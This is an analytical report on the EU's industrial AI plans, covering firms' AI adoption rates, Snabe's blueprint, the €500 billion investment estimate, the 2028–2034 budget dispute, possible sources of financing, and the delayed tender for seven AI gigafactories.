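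A more basic objection to use rates is that they treat all users alike. A firm that drafts its newsletter with a chatbot counts the same as a firm of equal size that has reorganised its factory around AI. Colajanni notes that many companies are still running pilot projects, and most of the firms in the Eurobarometer poll used AI in a limited and experimental way. Von der Leyen made much the same point in her September speech to Parliament. B.T.'s *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (2026) reported her as saying that the key was to create the value that AI had not yet delivered.

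The objection is right about high adoption rates, since Finland's 66% shows that most Finnish firms have bought or tried AI tools but shows little about what the tools are worth. It is weaker against low rates, because a firm that uses no AI gets no value from it, and 95% of Romanian firms use none, according to Eurostat. The bank's count of firms that use AI in several areas is a better guide than the headline rate, though it still measures how widely firms use AI rather than what they gain.

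### The Apply AI strategy

The Commission's main existing programme is the Apply AI strategy, which followed its broader AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025. The strategy covers the public sector and ten industrial sectors, from healthcare and carmaking to energy and culture. Under it, the Commission asks organisations to consider AI whenever they face an important decision, and is turning the EU's network of digital advice centres into places where smaller firms can get help with AI. The Commission put about €1 billion behind the strategy, mostly from existing programmes. That pays for advice, trials and demonstrations, but it is too little to fund much adoption directly across so many sectors and 27 countries.

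The Apply AI Summit closed the European AI Innovation Month in Brussels on 17 November. The month gave officials, companies and researchers a chance to show how industry uses AI. Such a conference cannot change the strategy or its budget, and EUbusiness and the Dutch technology site IO+ did not mention the summit in their reports on the blueprint two weeks later.

Von der Leyen had already narrowed the aim in her September speech. She argued that Europe does not have to develop the most advanced technology itself to get the most value from it, and should instead use the data that its manufacturers, farms and hospitals hold to solve specific problems. She repeated the point about industrial data on her way into the Dublin meeting, and B.T. reported that she hoped for the leaders' support.

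Danish experts disagreed about the idea. Thomas Bolander, a professor of logic and AI at the Technical University of Denmark, was surprised by the suggestion that Europe should not develop its own models and thought it dangerous not to control the whole chain. He expects many more breakthroughs in algorithms, which could make models more powerful and reduce their energy use. Mikkel Flyverbom of Copenhagen Business School was relieved, because he thinks the race would be ruinously expensive and Europe would lose it anyway. In his view, American companies have made it cheaper for Europeans to adapt advanced tools to their own needs, though he accepts that this carries a risk of dependence.

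For business use alone, Flyverbom has the better argument. A hospital or a factory can start with a model that already exists, and waiting for a European one would only delay its use of AI. Bolander worries that the supplier could later raise the price or cut off access, a risk that adoption rates can't measure.

### The Snabe blueprint

The blueprint comes from Jim Hagemann Snabe, a Danish executive who once jointly led the software company SAP. The Commission made him special envoy for industrial AI to advise von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, and to write a report (European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*). He had until March 2027 but delivered a first version on 30 November because AI was moving so fast, according to *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (Vyggo, 2026). This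 version, *Europe's Industrial AI Opportunity*, is Part A.

This is probably the first part of the Commission's work on selected sectors, which von der Leyen promised in Dublin to deliver within two weeks. It arrived after 17 days. However, B.T. reported on the morning of the summit that the Commission would present its first sector proposal in December, so something more official may still follow.

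Snabe chose six sectors: health, transport, food and farming, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. He also examined four foundations of industrial AI: AI models, governance, energy and computing power, and semiconductors. He proposed ten initiatives, each with a vision for 2030 and steps to take within 12 months (EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026)). The sectors and foundations also total ten, so there may be one initiative for each.

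The initiatives that EUbusiness lists include AI for preventive healthcare, precision agriculture, responsible defence systems, a stronger position in advanced chips, and a larger European share of the world's computing capacity. Precision agriculture means using data to decide, field by field or even plant by plant, how much water, fertiliser or pesticide to apply. Snabe also wants four changes that would help in every sector:

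- simpler rules
- more sharing of data
- certification of AI models
- targeted financing

According to *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας* (Gaveas, 2026), the report also contains proposals on taxation and the welfare state. These proposals are part of the debate about jobs.

Neither EUbusiness nor Vyggo says how much these plans would cost. The closest thing to funding is the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which the Commission proposed the week before, together with its delayed Quantum Act. EUbusiness presents the fund as a response to Europe's shortage of investment in critical technology and doesn't suggest that it would pay for the ten initiatives.

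The four changes deal with some of the barriers companies report. In the Eurobarometer poll, 50% of firms cited high investment costs, 49% legal uncertainty and 48% a lack of expertise. Financing addresses the cost, while simpler rules and certification could reduce the uncertainty. A certificate would let a small manufacturer buy a model without judging its safety alone. It could also become another document to pay for, depending on who issues it and whether customers start to insist on it.

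Expertise is missing from the four. The individual initiatives may deal with it, but it deserves more prominence. In the bank's survey, 79% of EU firms said that a shortage of skilled staff was an obstacle to investment of any kind, more than cited energy costs or regulation. Colajanni's results also suggest that expertise is a problem for small firms, since they lag everywhere and are the least able to hire specialists.

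Success would also be hard to see in the statistics, because neither the bank nor Eurostat includes farms or hospitals in its figures for business use. If every hospital in Europe adopted AI for screening patients next year, the 37% and the 20% would not change. None of the initiatives that EUbusiness and Vyggo describe has a target for the share of firms using AI, either. That is defensible, since such shares are a poor guide to value, but the Commission would then need another measure for each sector, such as illnesses detected early or fertiliser saved per hectare, to avoid the temptation to quote whichever adoption figure has risen.

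### Who could carry it out

The blueprint is a non-binding roadmap (The News International, *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race*, 2026). Snabe is an adviser and cannot commit the Commission, which has said only that it will review his recommendations. It is also collecting comments through an online questionnaire.

The 12 months allowed for these steps, counted from publication, run out at the end of November 2027. That is probably too soon for a new law on data sharing or certification if lawmaking continues at its 2026 pace. The steps that fit the deadline are those the Commission can take with its existing powers and money, or those companies take themselves.

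National governments could move faster than the EU in some of the six sectors, because they organise and largely pay for healthcare and they buy weapons. A prime minister who agrees with the chapter on preventive medicine can start at home the following week, without conclusions or a vote in Brussels. For the parts that need common rules, the leaders can jointly send the Commission a request with dates, which they could put into formal conclusions in March.

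Part B might arrive at about the same time. EUbusiness and Vyggo don't give its contents or publication date, but the obvious guess is March 2027, the original deadline for the whole report. In that case the leaders would discuss AI on 5 February with only the first half of their envoy's advice, and the costs, if Part B contains them, would come too late for that discussion.

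## The €500 billion estimate and the promised financing proposal

The figure von der Leyen gave in Dublin, at least €500 billion, is the closest available estimate of the total cost of Europe's AI plans. She also promised an ambitious financing proposal for "the next meeting". As of 6 December there is no sign of a proposal on that scale. The leaders have also failed to agree on the long-term budget, which would have to supply much of the public money.

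### What the €500 billion is for

Reports of her press conference differ on what the money would buy. Xinhua tied it to Europe's broader ambitions for technological sovereignty. trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), an Austrian news agency report, gave computing power and Europe's own leading AI models as examples. B.T.'s *Von der Leyen* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Von der Leyen Cites at Least €500 Billion Computing Investment Need* (2026) linked the money to computing power.

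The fullest account of the speech, from Anadolu Ajansı, strongly suggests that the €500 billion is for AI, while the promised proposal is about technological sovereignty and could be wider. In that account, von der Leyen explained why Europe needs more computing capacity to develop its own models, then said that the AI goals she had described required huge investment and gave the estimate. She talked about paying for technological independence only later, when she came to the EU budget. Xinhua seems to have conflated the two.

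"AI goals" is still vague, but she then said that Europe lacked large investments in chips, computing capacity and the most advanced models, so the estimate very probably includes all of these. She does not mention energy or raw materials in connection with it in any of the reports. That is a large gap, because somebody has to pay for a computing centre's power supply and grid connection.

None of the reports gives a period either, so the annual amount is unclear. Over the seven years of the next long-term budget, €500 billion would be about €71 billion a year, or roughly 0.4% of the EU's annual output. Over the four years from 2027 to 2030, it would be €125 billion a year. Even the higher figure is about a tenth of the €1.2 trillion of extra investment a year that Draghi thinks Europe needs for all purposes.

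Von der Leyen's €500 billion estimate is also modest by American standards. In February 2026, Amazon alone announced plans to invest about $200 billion that year, much of it in AI. That is about €181 billion at the exchange rate Xinhua used in its Dublin report, so €500 billion would match less than three years of Amazon's investment at that rate.

She said the number came from "our own estimates", according to B.T., but the Commission does not appear to have published the calculation. Until it does, the €500 billion is best read as an order of magnitude. EconoTimes rightly calls it a stated need rather than an adopted EU funding goal. NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026) overstated the news in its headline on 30 November, since what the Commission received that day was Snabe's non-binding blueprint.

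Von der Leyen expects the money to come from private investment and the next EU budget, according to trend.at, which gave no proportions. In February 2025 she launched InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for gigafactories (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*, 2025). In her speech in Paris that day, she attributed €150 billion of the total to pledges from companies and investors and €50 billion to InvestAI itself. If the same split applied to the €500 billion, about €375 billion would be private and €125 billion public.

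That is a guess, and it is also unclear whether the €500 billion includes the €200 billion from 2025. If it does, Europe has to find another €300 billion, and if it doesn't, the combined target is €700 billion.

### Which meeting she meant

Taken literally, "the next meeting" was the special European Council of 26 and 27 November, 13 days after Dublin. She had just been talking about the long-term budget, which came first on that meeting's agenda. But the published agenda listed only the budget, Ukraine's financing and the leadership of the European Central Bank, not AI (European Council, 2026).

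The other obvious reading is that the promise refers to 5 February, when the leaders are next due to discuss AI. They also usually hold a formal meeting in mid-December, but nobody has linked the promise to it.

Von der Leyen most likely meant February. A November date would have given the Commission only thirteen days to prepare a plan for hundreds of billions of euros and present it to leaders who were arguing about a smaller budget. If she meant November, she appears to have missed the date.

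The Commission proposed the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund in the week of the November meeting, and both its subject and its timing fit her promise. However, an equity fund buys stakes in companies, which is only part of what she described in Dublin, where she also talked about the EU budget and private savings. There is no sign that she offered the fund to the leaders as the ambitious proposal she had promised.

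The form of the proposal is also open. The Commission published its plan for the long-term budget in July 2025, and asking for much more would be awkward while governments are cutting that plan. Von der Leyen is more likely to present something like InvestAI, with a large headline total, a smaller amount of public money and an assumption about how much private investment will follow. Such a plan could be ready for Alden Biesen even without a budget deal, but its public funding would remain provisional.

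### The November budget talks

Costa presented his version of the 2028–2034 budget on 21 November, five days before the leaders met (European Council, *Multiannual Financial Framework*, 2026). In 2025 prices, it totalled €1.58 trillion, compared with the Commission's €1.76 trillion (Público, *Costa propone recortar el presupuesto europeo para 2028-2034 hasta el 10%*, 2026).

Bonini (2026), in *Bilancio pluriennale, Costa propone 181 miliardi di tagli*, put the cut at €181 billion, while The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026) put it at €204 billion. The first figure is almost certainly in 2025 prices and the second in current prices, which allow for expected inflation up to 2034. The Commission's plan comes to nearly €2 trillion in current prices, about 12.6% more than in 2025 prices, and adding 12.6% to €181 billion gives €204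 billion.

Costa's smaller budget would still raise spending on competitiveness by 120% and on defence by 232% from 2021–2027 levels, The Brussels Times reported, and would double support for migration and border control. National contributions would stay close to current levels. Costa wanted to keep them "reasonable", according to The Irish Times' *EU leaders ‘light years away’ from landing deal* (2026).

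Increases of that size put pressure on the rest of the budget. The single market, innovation and digital technology receive about an eighth of the current total. If the total stayed the same and this part grew by 120%, it would rise from 12.5% to 27.5% of the budget. Everything else, mostly farm payments and regional funds, would shrink from 87.5% to 72.5%, a cut of about 17%. A growing budget would soften this effect but not remove it.

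Germany and the Netherlands, which pay more into the EU budget than they get back, want a smaller total. Germany rejected the Commission's increase on the day it appeared. Both countries also want a larger share of the money to go to competitiveness and defence, so Costa's version moves toward their position on both the size of the budget and how it is divided. Sweden and Austria have usually argued for smaller EU budgets too.

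Poland, Spain, Greece and most other countries in the south and east defend the regional funds (cohesion policy), which pay for projects such as transport and training in poorer areas. France and Ireland are among the strongest defenders of farm payments. Agreement is hard partly because these camps overlap. France wants to protect its farmers, but it also wants a much larger European effort in technology, funded partly by joint borrowing. It could therefore still reject a compromise that gives Germany its priorities.

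The leaders negotiated over the budget for 15 hours and stopped early on 27 November without a deal. Bazaios (2026) wrote in *Ευρωπαϊκός προϋπολογισμός*, a report for a Greek news site that focused on Greece's own red lines, that the talks exposed deep disagreements about Europe's economic and strategic priorities. On the first day, the Irish Times had described the leaders as "light years away" from agreement. The size of the European Competitiveness Fund is therefore as uncertain as it was in Dublin.

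Parliament's lead negotiators raised the opposite objection to Germany's, rejecting Costa's version as too small (The Brussels Times, *EU Parliament clashes with Council over budget cuts in long-term plan*, 2026). They put it at 0.97% of the EU's gross national income, compared with the 1.11% agreed for the current budget in 2020. Both figures exclude the cost of the debt from the EU's pandemic recovery plan. Siegfried Mureșan, one of the negotiators, said this level would not pay for competitiveness, defence and innovation without affecting regional and farm spending.

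### Vetoes and the year-end deadline

Such a dispute is hard to end because governments must agree unanimously. Under Article 312 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Parliament must also consent by a majority of all its members, which means at least 361 of 720.

A government can let the budget through by abstaining, but one vote against blocks it. Parliament must also consent. A deal small enough for Germany to accept could still be too small for Parliament, although its members might hesitate to reject a text that all 27 governments had finally accepted.

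Governments set themselves a political, not legal, deadline of the end of 2026 for a budget deal. Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) reported serious doubt about whether they would drop their red lines in time. A deal by then would leave all of 2027 to finish the laws behind each spending programme. It would also come before the French presidential election in April 2027, whose winner might want to reopen whatever Macron had accepted.

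Missing the deadline would not be unusual. The leaders settled the current budget less than six months before it began, and the equivalent date this time is July 2027. If they still had no deal by the end of that year, the 2027 spending limits would carry over into 2028 under the same Article 312, so the EU would keep running. But the laws behind many existing programmes expire with the current budget, and the Competitiveness Fund would not exist until Parliament and the ministers had adopted its own law. Because extending an old programme for a year is much easier than starting a new one, a delay would hurt AI more than farming.

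### Where the money could come from

No existing or proposed source comes close to providing €500 billion for AI. The table shows what the main sources could contribute under generous assumptions, including that all the money goes to AI. The amounts cannot be added together because some overlap and several are hypothetical.

| Source | Amount | Share of €500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness Fund, digital part, as proposed in 2025 | €51.5 billion over seven years | 10% |
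| The same, if cut as much as the whole budget in Costa's version | About €46 billion | 9% |
| Scaleup Europe Fund | About €5 billion | 1% |
| European Investment Bank's technology programme, 2025–2027 | €70 billion | 14% |
| Digital tax at the yield the Commission expected in 2018 | About €35 billion over seven years | 7% |
| One hundredth of households' bank deposits | About €100 billion | 20% |
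| Joint borrowing on the scale of SAFE, the defence loan programme | €150 billion | 30% |

The Commission presented the Competitiveness Fund in July 2025 as worth €409 billion in current prices. That total includes €175 billion for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which leaves about €234 billion for the fund itself. More than half of that is for defence, security and space. The €51.5 billion for "digital leadership" has to cover chips, quantum technology, cybersecurity and networks as well as AI. Horizon Europe would add some research money, but universities and laboratories in every field compete for it.

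In the current negotiating position, Costa's 120% figure covers competitiveness as a whole and does not set the digital share. The €46 billion in the table assumes that the digital part is cut by the same 10% as the total budget. Costa could protect the digital part, since competitiveness is one of his priorities, but the negotiations could just as easily make it smaller.

The Scaleup Europe Fund is narrower and is meant to invest in young technology companies that have outgrown start-up funding and would otherwise look for American money. According to Anadolu Ajansı, von der Leyen told reporters in Dublin that the Commission had set it up because many companies could not find the support they needed to grow. Its planned size is about €5 billion, much of it from private investors. A few large investments in AI developers or chip designers could use up most of that, and the fund could not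 pay for Europe's computing centres.

EIB lending is a more substantial source. The bank's TechEU programme aims to provide €70 billion in loans, guarantees and equity between 2025 and 2027, and to bring total investment in technology to €250 billion. Most of that period has passed, and the programme covers all kinds of technology, so the 14% in the table is a very generous estimate. The bank also needs its loans repaid, so its lending suits a computing centre with customers under contract better than a laboratory training a model that may not work.

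The EIB made a start on AI in December 2025, when it signed a memorandum with the Commission to advise groups that want to build gigafactories, according to community.era.gv.at (2025), an Austrian portal on European research. The advice is meant to turn their ideas into projects fit for a bank loan. The EIB may then lend to some of them, but the memorandum doesn't commit it to do so, since the reported terms mention "potential" co-financing.

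New revenue for the EU budget mostly wouldn't solve the financing problem. Costa's November version includes a tax on large technology companies, according to Euronews' *EU budget* (2026). When the Commission proposed a 3% tax on some digital revenue in 2018, it expected to raise about €5 billion a year. Digital companies are much larger now, so a similar tax would raise more. But the budget limits how much the EU can spend, whatever its income. Unless governments raise that limit, a new tax only reduces their own contributions.

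New revenue is also harder to approve than the budget. The ministers must agree unanimously, and every country must then ratify the decision, often by a vote in its parliament. Ireland, where several American technology companies have their European headquarters, opposed the 2018 tax, and the United States has threatened tariffs over digital taxes.

The savings and investment union is potentially the largest source of financing and the least certain. It has no money of its own, but its laws are meant to move some of Europeans' bank deposits, which the Commission puts at about €10 trillion, into companies. Moving 5% of the deposits would provide €500 billion, the same as von der Leyen's estimate, but only a fraction would go to AI. If a tenth of the money moved went into European AI, chips and computing, that would be €50 billion, about as much as the digital part of the Competitiveness Fund.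 Governments also cannot direct the savings, and many people would reasonably choose a global fund invested largely in American shares.

Only joint borrowing could produce the whole sum quickly. The EU's pandemic recovery plan allowed it to borrow up to €750 billion in 2018 prices, so markets have lent to it on this scale before. But that plan needed the agreement of every government and ratification in all 27 countries, and governments presented it as a one-off response to an emergency. Repayment begins in 2028 and would take about €24 billion a year from the next budget under the Commission's proposal. In early 2026, Germany refused joint borrowing for investment, and governments that want a smaller EU budget have little reason to accept more EU debt.

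SAFE, the EU's defence loan scheme, is a less ambitious model for joint borrowing. The EU raises the money and lends it to governments, which repay it. If the leaders copied this for AI, heavily indebted countries would add to their own debts, though often at lower interest rates than they could get alone. The AI scheme would also need a legal basis other than the emergency clause used for defence.

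Some current programmes are small compared with these amounts. EconoTimes reported that the Commission had committed €525 million to a chip design platform in November 2026, which is about 0.1% of the €500 billion. The seven planned gigafactories, with about €30 billion of public and private money, would account for about 6%.

If the public share were a quarter, as in the InvestAI announcement, governments and EU bodies would need to find €125 billion. The digital part of the Competitiveness Fund and the EIB's technology programme total €121.5 billion, but both have many other uses, and the EIB programme ends before the fund begins. Even so, the comparison suggests that a public contribution on this scale would be difficult but possible, provided that private investors supply the other €375 billion.

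### Public money and market barriers

Private investors will have to provide most of the €500 billion under any realistic plan, since the whole sum is nearly a third of Costa's seven-year budget for everything the EU does. The main disagreement is about why they have not already done so.

Supporters of public funding think some of these investments are worth making even though they are too risky for a sensible private investor. A cluster of computers for training a leading model can cost billions of euros before it earns anything. Its chips become outdated within about five years, and a European developer may never win enough customers to pay for them. Even if the project works, much of the benefit goes to people who didn't invest in it. For example, a hospital is safer if no foreign supplier can cut it off, but it doesn't pay the computing centre's investors for that safety. A government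 can take this benefit into account, but a pension fund has to invest in its pensioners' interests.

Costa at least partly took this side in Dublin. According to Anadolu Ajansı, he said that Europe must mobilise public as well as private investment to develop its own competitive models, and that it would need considerable extra funding to catch up with its rivals.

Timing is a serious weakness in the case. Money from the next budget cannot be spent before January 2028, and equipment bought that year would be outdated before the budget ended in 2034. A grant can therefore buy one generation of machines, but revenue from customers has to pay for the next. Governments may also support companies because they are national favourites, and find it hard to withdraw that support once they have publicly backed a project.

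People who put market barriers first point out that Europe has plenty of savings. Letta's 2024 report on the single market estimated that about €300 billion of them leave for other markets every year, mainly the United States. At that rate, the €500 billion would leave in 20 months. On this view, Europe lacks attractive places to invest, partly because its market is still divided. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that barriers between EU countries had the same effect as a tariff of about 44% on goods and 110% on services. An AI company facing 27 sets of company, tax and employment rules grows more slowly than an American one, so investors will pay less for it.

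Von der Leyen's remarks in Dublin give this argument some support. According to B.T., she said that Europe creates more AI start-ups than the United States but that many of them do not get the funding they need. If she is right, Europe struggles to grow the many companies it starts. A divided market would tend to cause that problem, but so would a shortage of large investors willing to take risks.

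Removing barriers costs the EU budget very little and helps every industry, but it is slow, and the capital markets laws missed the leaders' June 2026 deadline. Even a perfect single market would not make anyone invest in European chips. A Dutch pension fund with fewer restrictions might buy more shares in Nvidia, the American chip maker.

For most of the money, the barriers matter more, because no public source is large enough to replace private investors who would rather go elsewhere. The case for public money is stronger for early and risky projects, particularly if it absorbs losses instead of paying the full cost. Suppose a project costs €100 million and a public fund puts in €25 million, agreeing to take the first losses. If the project loses €20 million, the private investors lose nothing. If it loses €60 million, they lose €35 million of their €75 million, so they still bear some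 risk, but less than they would without the fund.

Arrangements like this let the Commission turn €125 billion into €500 billion on paper. The private money is extra investment only if the investors would not have invested it anyway. In 2019 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's spending watchdog, found that an earlier EU investment fund had sometimes replaced other finance, and that reports had in some cases overstated how much extra investment it attracted. If von der Leyen brings the leaders a €500 billion plan in February, they should ask how much of the private money is new.

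## The seven planned AI gigafactories

An AI gigafactory is a very large computing centre for training and running advanced AI models. The Commission wants companies to build seven of them in the EU for about €30 billion, a third of it public money. As of 6 December there is no sign that any company has won a contract. After repeated delays to the call for bids, the deadline for four of the seven sites is now 4 February 2027, the day before the leaders are due at Alden Biesen.

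### What a gigafactory would contain

The EU already has 19 AI factories, which give researchers and start-ups access to EU-backed supercomputers. Investment in them totals €2.6 billion across 16 countries, or about €137 million per factory, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026). EuroHPC JU, through which the EU and national governments jointly buy supercomputers, also runs the call for the gigafactories. The Commission estimated that one gigafactory would need at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Even the lower figure is about 29 times the average investment in an AI factory.

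Companies would lead the gigafactories and sell computing time, and the public sector would be one large customer. In Spain, for example, the telecoms company Telefónica, the builder ACS and the bank Santander would together hold 47% of the company behind a site at Móra la Nova in Catalonia, according to Revista Ejecutivos' *Telefónica, ACS y Santander controlarán el 47 % de la gigafactoría* (2026).

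The call covers two sizes of site. For each, the table shows the minimum number of processors and the maximum EU funding, both from Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*, and the matching sum that national governments would pay.

| | Medium-sized site | Large site | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Processors in the first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
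| Processors in the second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money, second phase | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |
| National money, both phases | €500 million | €1 billion | €5 billion |

The minimum of 100,000 chips applies only to the three large sites, although *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) gave it for every site. A medium-sized gigafactory would open with about as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful AI factory has today.

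The actual number of chips may also be lower than the stated figures. In its preliminary slides from June, EuroHPC counted in "H100 equivalents", a unit based on the performance of a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. A site with newer, faster chips could reach the minimum with far fewer of them.

Estimates of the power demand vary widely. The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart* gave one gigawatt per site, about the output of a nuclear reactor. That would leave a great deal of room for expansion beyond the minimum size, since 100,000 H100s need about 140 megawatts. Each draws up to 700 watts, and the servers, network and cooling roughly double that. Alexandre (2026), in *La gigafactoria d’IA de Móra la Nova consumirà l’electricitat de 180.000 llars*, reports that the Spanish site would use as much electricity as 180,000 homes, an average of 72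 megawatts if a home uses 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year.

### From €20 billion to €30 billion

In February 2025, InvestAI set aside €20 billion for three to five gigafactories with 100,000 chips each, according to DCD's *Cities across Europe line up to host EU’s AI ‘gigafactories’* (2025).

By the deadline of 20 June 2025, companies and cities had submitted 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, worth more than €230 billion in total (Renewable Energy Industry, *EU launches multi-billion euro tender for AI gigafactories*). These were non-binding expressions of interest. A year later, The Next Web expected about ten groups to bid.

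EuroHPC also needed a legal mandate to support gigafactories. The ministers gave it one in Regulation 2026/150, which took effect on 20 January 2026. The regulation allowed either direct contributions to the sites or purchases of computing time. In the call, which opened on 30 July, EuroHPC and the governments chose to buy computing time.

An earlier plan, as The Next Web described it before the call opened, was for five sites and €20 billion. The EU would provide €4.1 billion, the host countries would match it, and private investors would supply the remaining €11.8 billion. EuroHPC's slides of 16 June 2026 already showed seven sites, with contract ceilings totalling €10 billion of public money. At the launch in July, the Commission said it expected at least €20 billion more from private investors, bringing the total to the €30 billion that von der Leyen repeated in Dublin. Telecompaper's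 *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* attributed the extra sites to strong interest in 2025.

Only €1.8 billion of the €10 billion increase in planned investment is public money, which rose from €8.2 billion to €10 billion. The Commission hopes companies will invest the other €8.2 billion. The number of sites rose by 40%, but the minimum number of processors rose by only 20%, from 500,000 to 600,000, because four of the sites are now smaller. The average cost per site rose slightly, from about €4 billion to €4.3 billion.

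Sedlák, by contrast, writes in *Sliby vs. realita*, a report for the Czech technology site Lupa.cz, that the Commission first wanted to invest €20 billion and ended up with €10 billion, including the national contributions. The original announcement could be read that way because it referred to a €20 billion fund. Later versions used the same figure for public and private money combined.

### Who pays and when

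Under the preliminary terms, the companies would have to raise the construction money themselves. The EU and the governments would start paying only once a site was running, every quarter, for computing time already delivered. A long public contract should make it easier for the companies to borrow.

For a large site, the EU and the host government would each buy up to €200 million of computing time in the first phase and up to €800 million in the second, when the site expands, for a maximum of €2 billion in total. France has said it will order €100 million of computing for its ministries, researchers and hospitals if a French project wins. That amount equals the national share for the first phase of a medium-sized site.

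Only the first phase has secure EU funding, about €1 billion for all seven sites. The other €4 billion of EU money, and the €4 billion of national money that would match it, depend on the 2028–2034 budget, which the leaders failed to agree in November. Together they make up €8 billion of the €10 billion in public money. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), published the day the call opened, also pointed out that most of the EU's share depends on that budget.

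### Why the plan had stalled by November 2026

The Commission first aimed to open the call by the end of 2025, according to TelcoTitans' *EC’s AI Gigafactory timetable is already slipping*. It then moved the opening to May 2026 and finally to July. Bids were due on 12 November, but in October the Commission extended the deadline to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received no offers. This was weak evidence of low interest, because three weeks remained and bidders for large contracts tend to submit at the last minute.

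On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline for bids for the four medium-sized sites to 4 February, but kept the 3 December deadline for the three large ones. For technical reasons, it also told bidders to use new submission links and to resubmit any tenders they had already sent.

On the morning of the Dublin summit, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*, blamed the stall on the fight between governments over competitiveness spending in the EU's 2028–2034 budget. In its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), EuroHPC JU instead explained the extension as time for governments to "complete their national budgetary procedures and submit financial commitments", which concern their own budgets rather than the EU's.

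The dates fit EuroHPC's explanation. In its June slides, EuroHPC required governments to make binding commitments six weeks before bids closed, which meant by 22 October for the 3 December deadline. Two weeks later, it extended the deadline for the medium-sized sites only, so some of the 13 governments in that group had probably not committed their money. That group has five possible hosts (Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland) and eight countries that would only contribute. The possible hosts of large sites are Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain.

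Jan Kavalírek, who works on the Czech bid at the telecoms company CRA, told Lupa.cz that another unexpected delay looked unprofessional and that such a complex project needs predictability and clear rules. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that unclear demand and uncertainty about when the subsidies would arrive were putting partners off (Kyriasoglou, Volpicelli and Hernanz Lizarraga, *EU's AI Data Center Plans Stumble Due to Delays, Funding Issues*). The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, lost enthusiasm because the tender was long and complicated, and is building a data centre south of Berlin without waiting for the EU.

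Stanciuc is therefore right about the larger problem but probably wrong about the November delay. The budget dispute makes the second phase uncertain, and a finance minister may well hesitate to promise matching funds when nobody knows whether there will be any money to match. But the plan had already lost about seven months before the call opened, mostly while the Commission worked out its own terms.

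As of 6 December, no list of bidders for the large sites appears to have been published. The Spanish group was still preparing in mid-November, when the Catalan government approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land for the project (Segre, *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d'IA*, 2026). Nokia, Telia and three other companies announced a Nordic-Baltic bid on 16 November (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026). The possible host countries in that region, Denmark and Finland, are both in the medium-sized group, so those companies have until February.

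EuroHPC's slides allow about seven weeks for checking and ranking bids. On that schedule it could choose the large sites around 21 January, or more likely later because of Christmas, and the medium-sized sites in late March. Companies then have up to 18 months from signing a contract to open, so medium-sized sites that use the full period would open in autumn 2028 at the earliest. When the call opened, the target was mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The second phase could take up to another year.

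### The target of 15% by 2030

Snabe's blueprint would raise Europe's computing capacity to 15% of the world total by 2030. EUbusiness gives no starting point or measurement method for this target, and the percentage depends heavily on the method used.

The International Energy Agency estimated that Europe accounted for about 15% of the electricity that data centres used worldwide in 2024, but most data centres at that time stored files and ran ordinary software. A 2025 assessment by the US Federal Reserve put the EU's share of high-end AI computing at about 5%, compared with 74% for the United States. Those figures come from a database of known AI supercomputers that covers only a fraction of the total, so 5% is a rough baseline.

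If Europe starts from 5%, it has to triple its share while the total keeps growing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Suppose that continues for the four years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030:

World: 3.3 × 3.3 × 3.3 × 3.3 ≈ 119 times today's capacity

Europe: 3 × 119 ≈ 356 times today's capacity

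Europe would have to multiply its capacity by about 4.3 every year. The world may well not keep up such a pace, since it would run short of power and chips. But a slowdown wouldn't make the target much easier relative to everyone else, because Europe's yearly growth factor would still have to be about 1.32 times the world's. If the world total only doubled each year, Europe would still need 48 times its present capacity.

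In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the Commission also aimed to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Tripling it would raise Europe's share of the world total from 5% to 15% only if that total did not grow.

The gigafactories would add very little to the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI put the total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so the 600,000 planned for the seven sites would have been about 4% of it. After one more year of 3.3-fold growth, their share would be 1.2%, and by the time the second phase is finished, probably in 2029, it would be well under 1%.

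Private investors would have to fund most of the computing capacity needed to reach the 15% target, so it matters whether the target counts all computers in Europe or only those that Europeans control. The Japanese investor SoftBank has announced up to €75 billion for data centres in France, two and a half times the cost of all seven gigafactories. Those centres would bring Europe closer to the target only if computers are counted by location rather than ownership.

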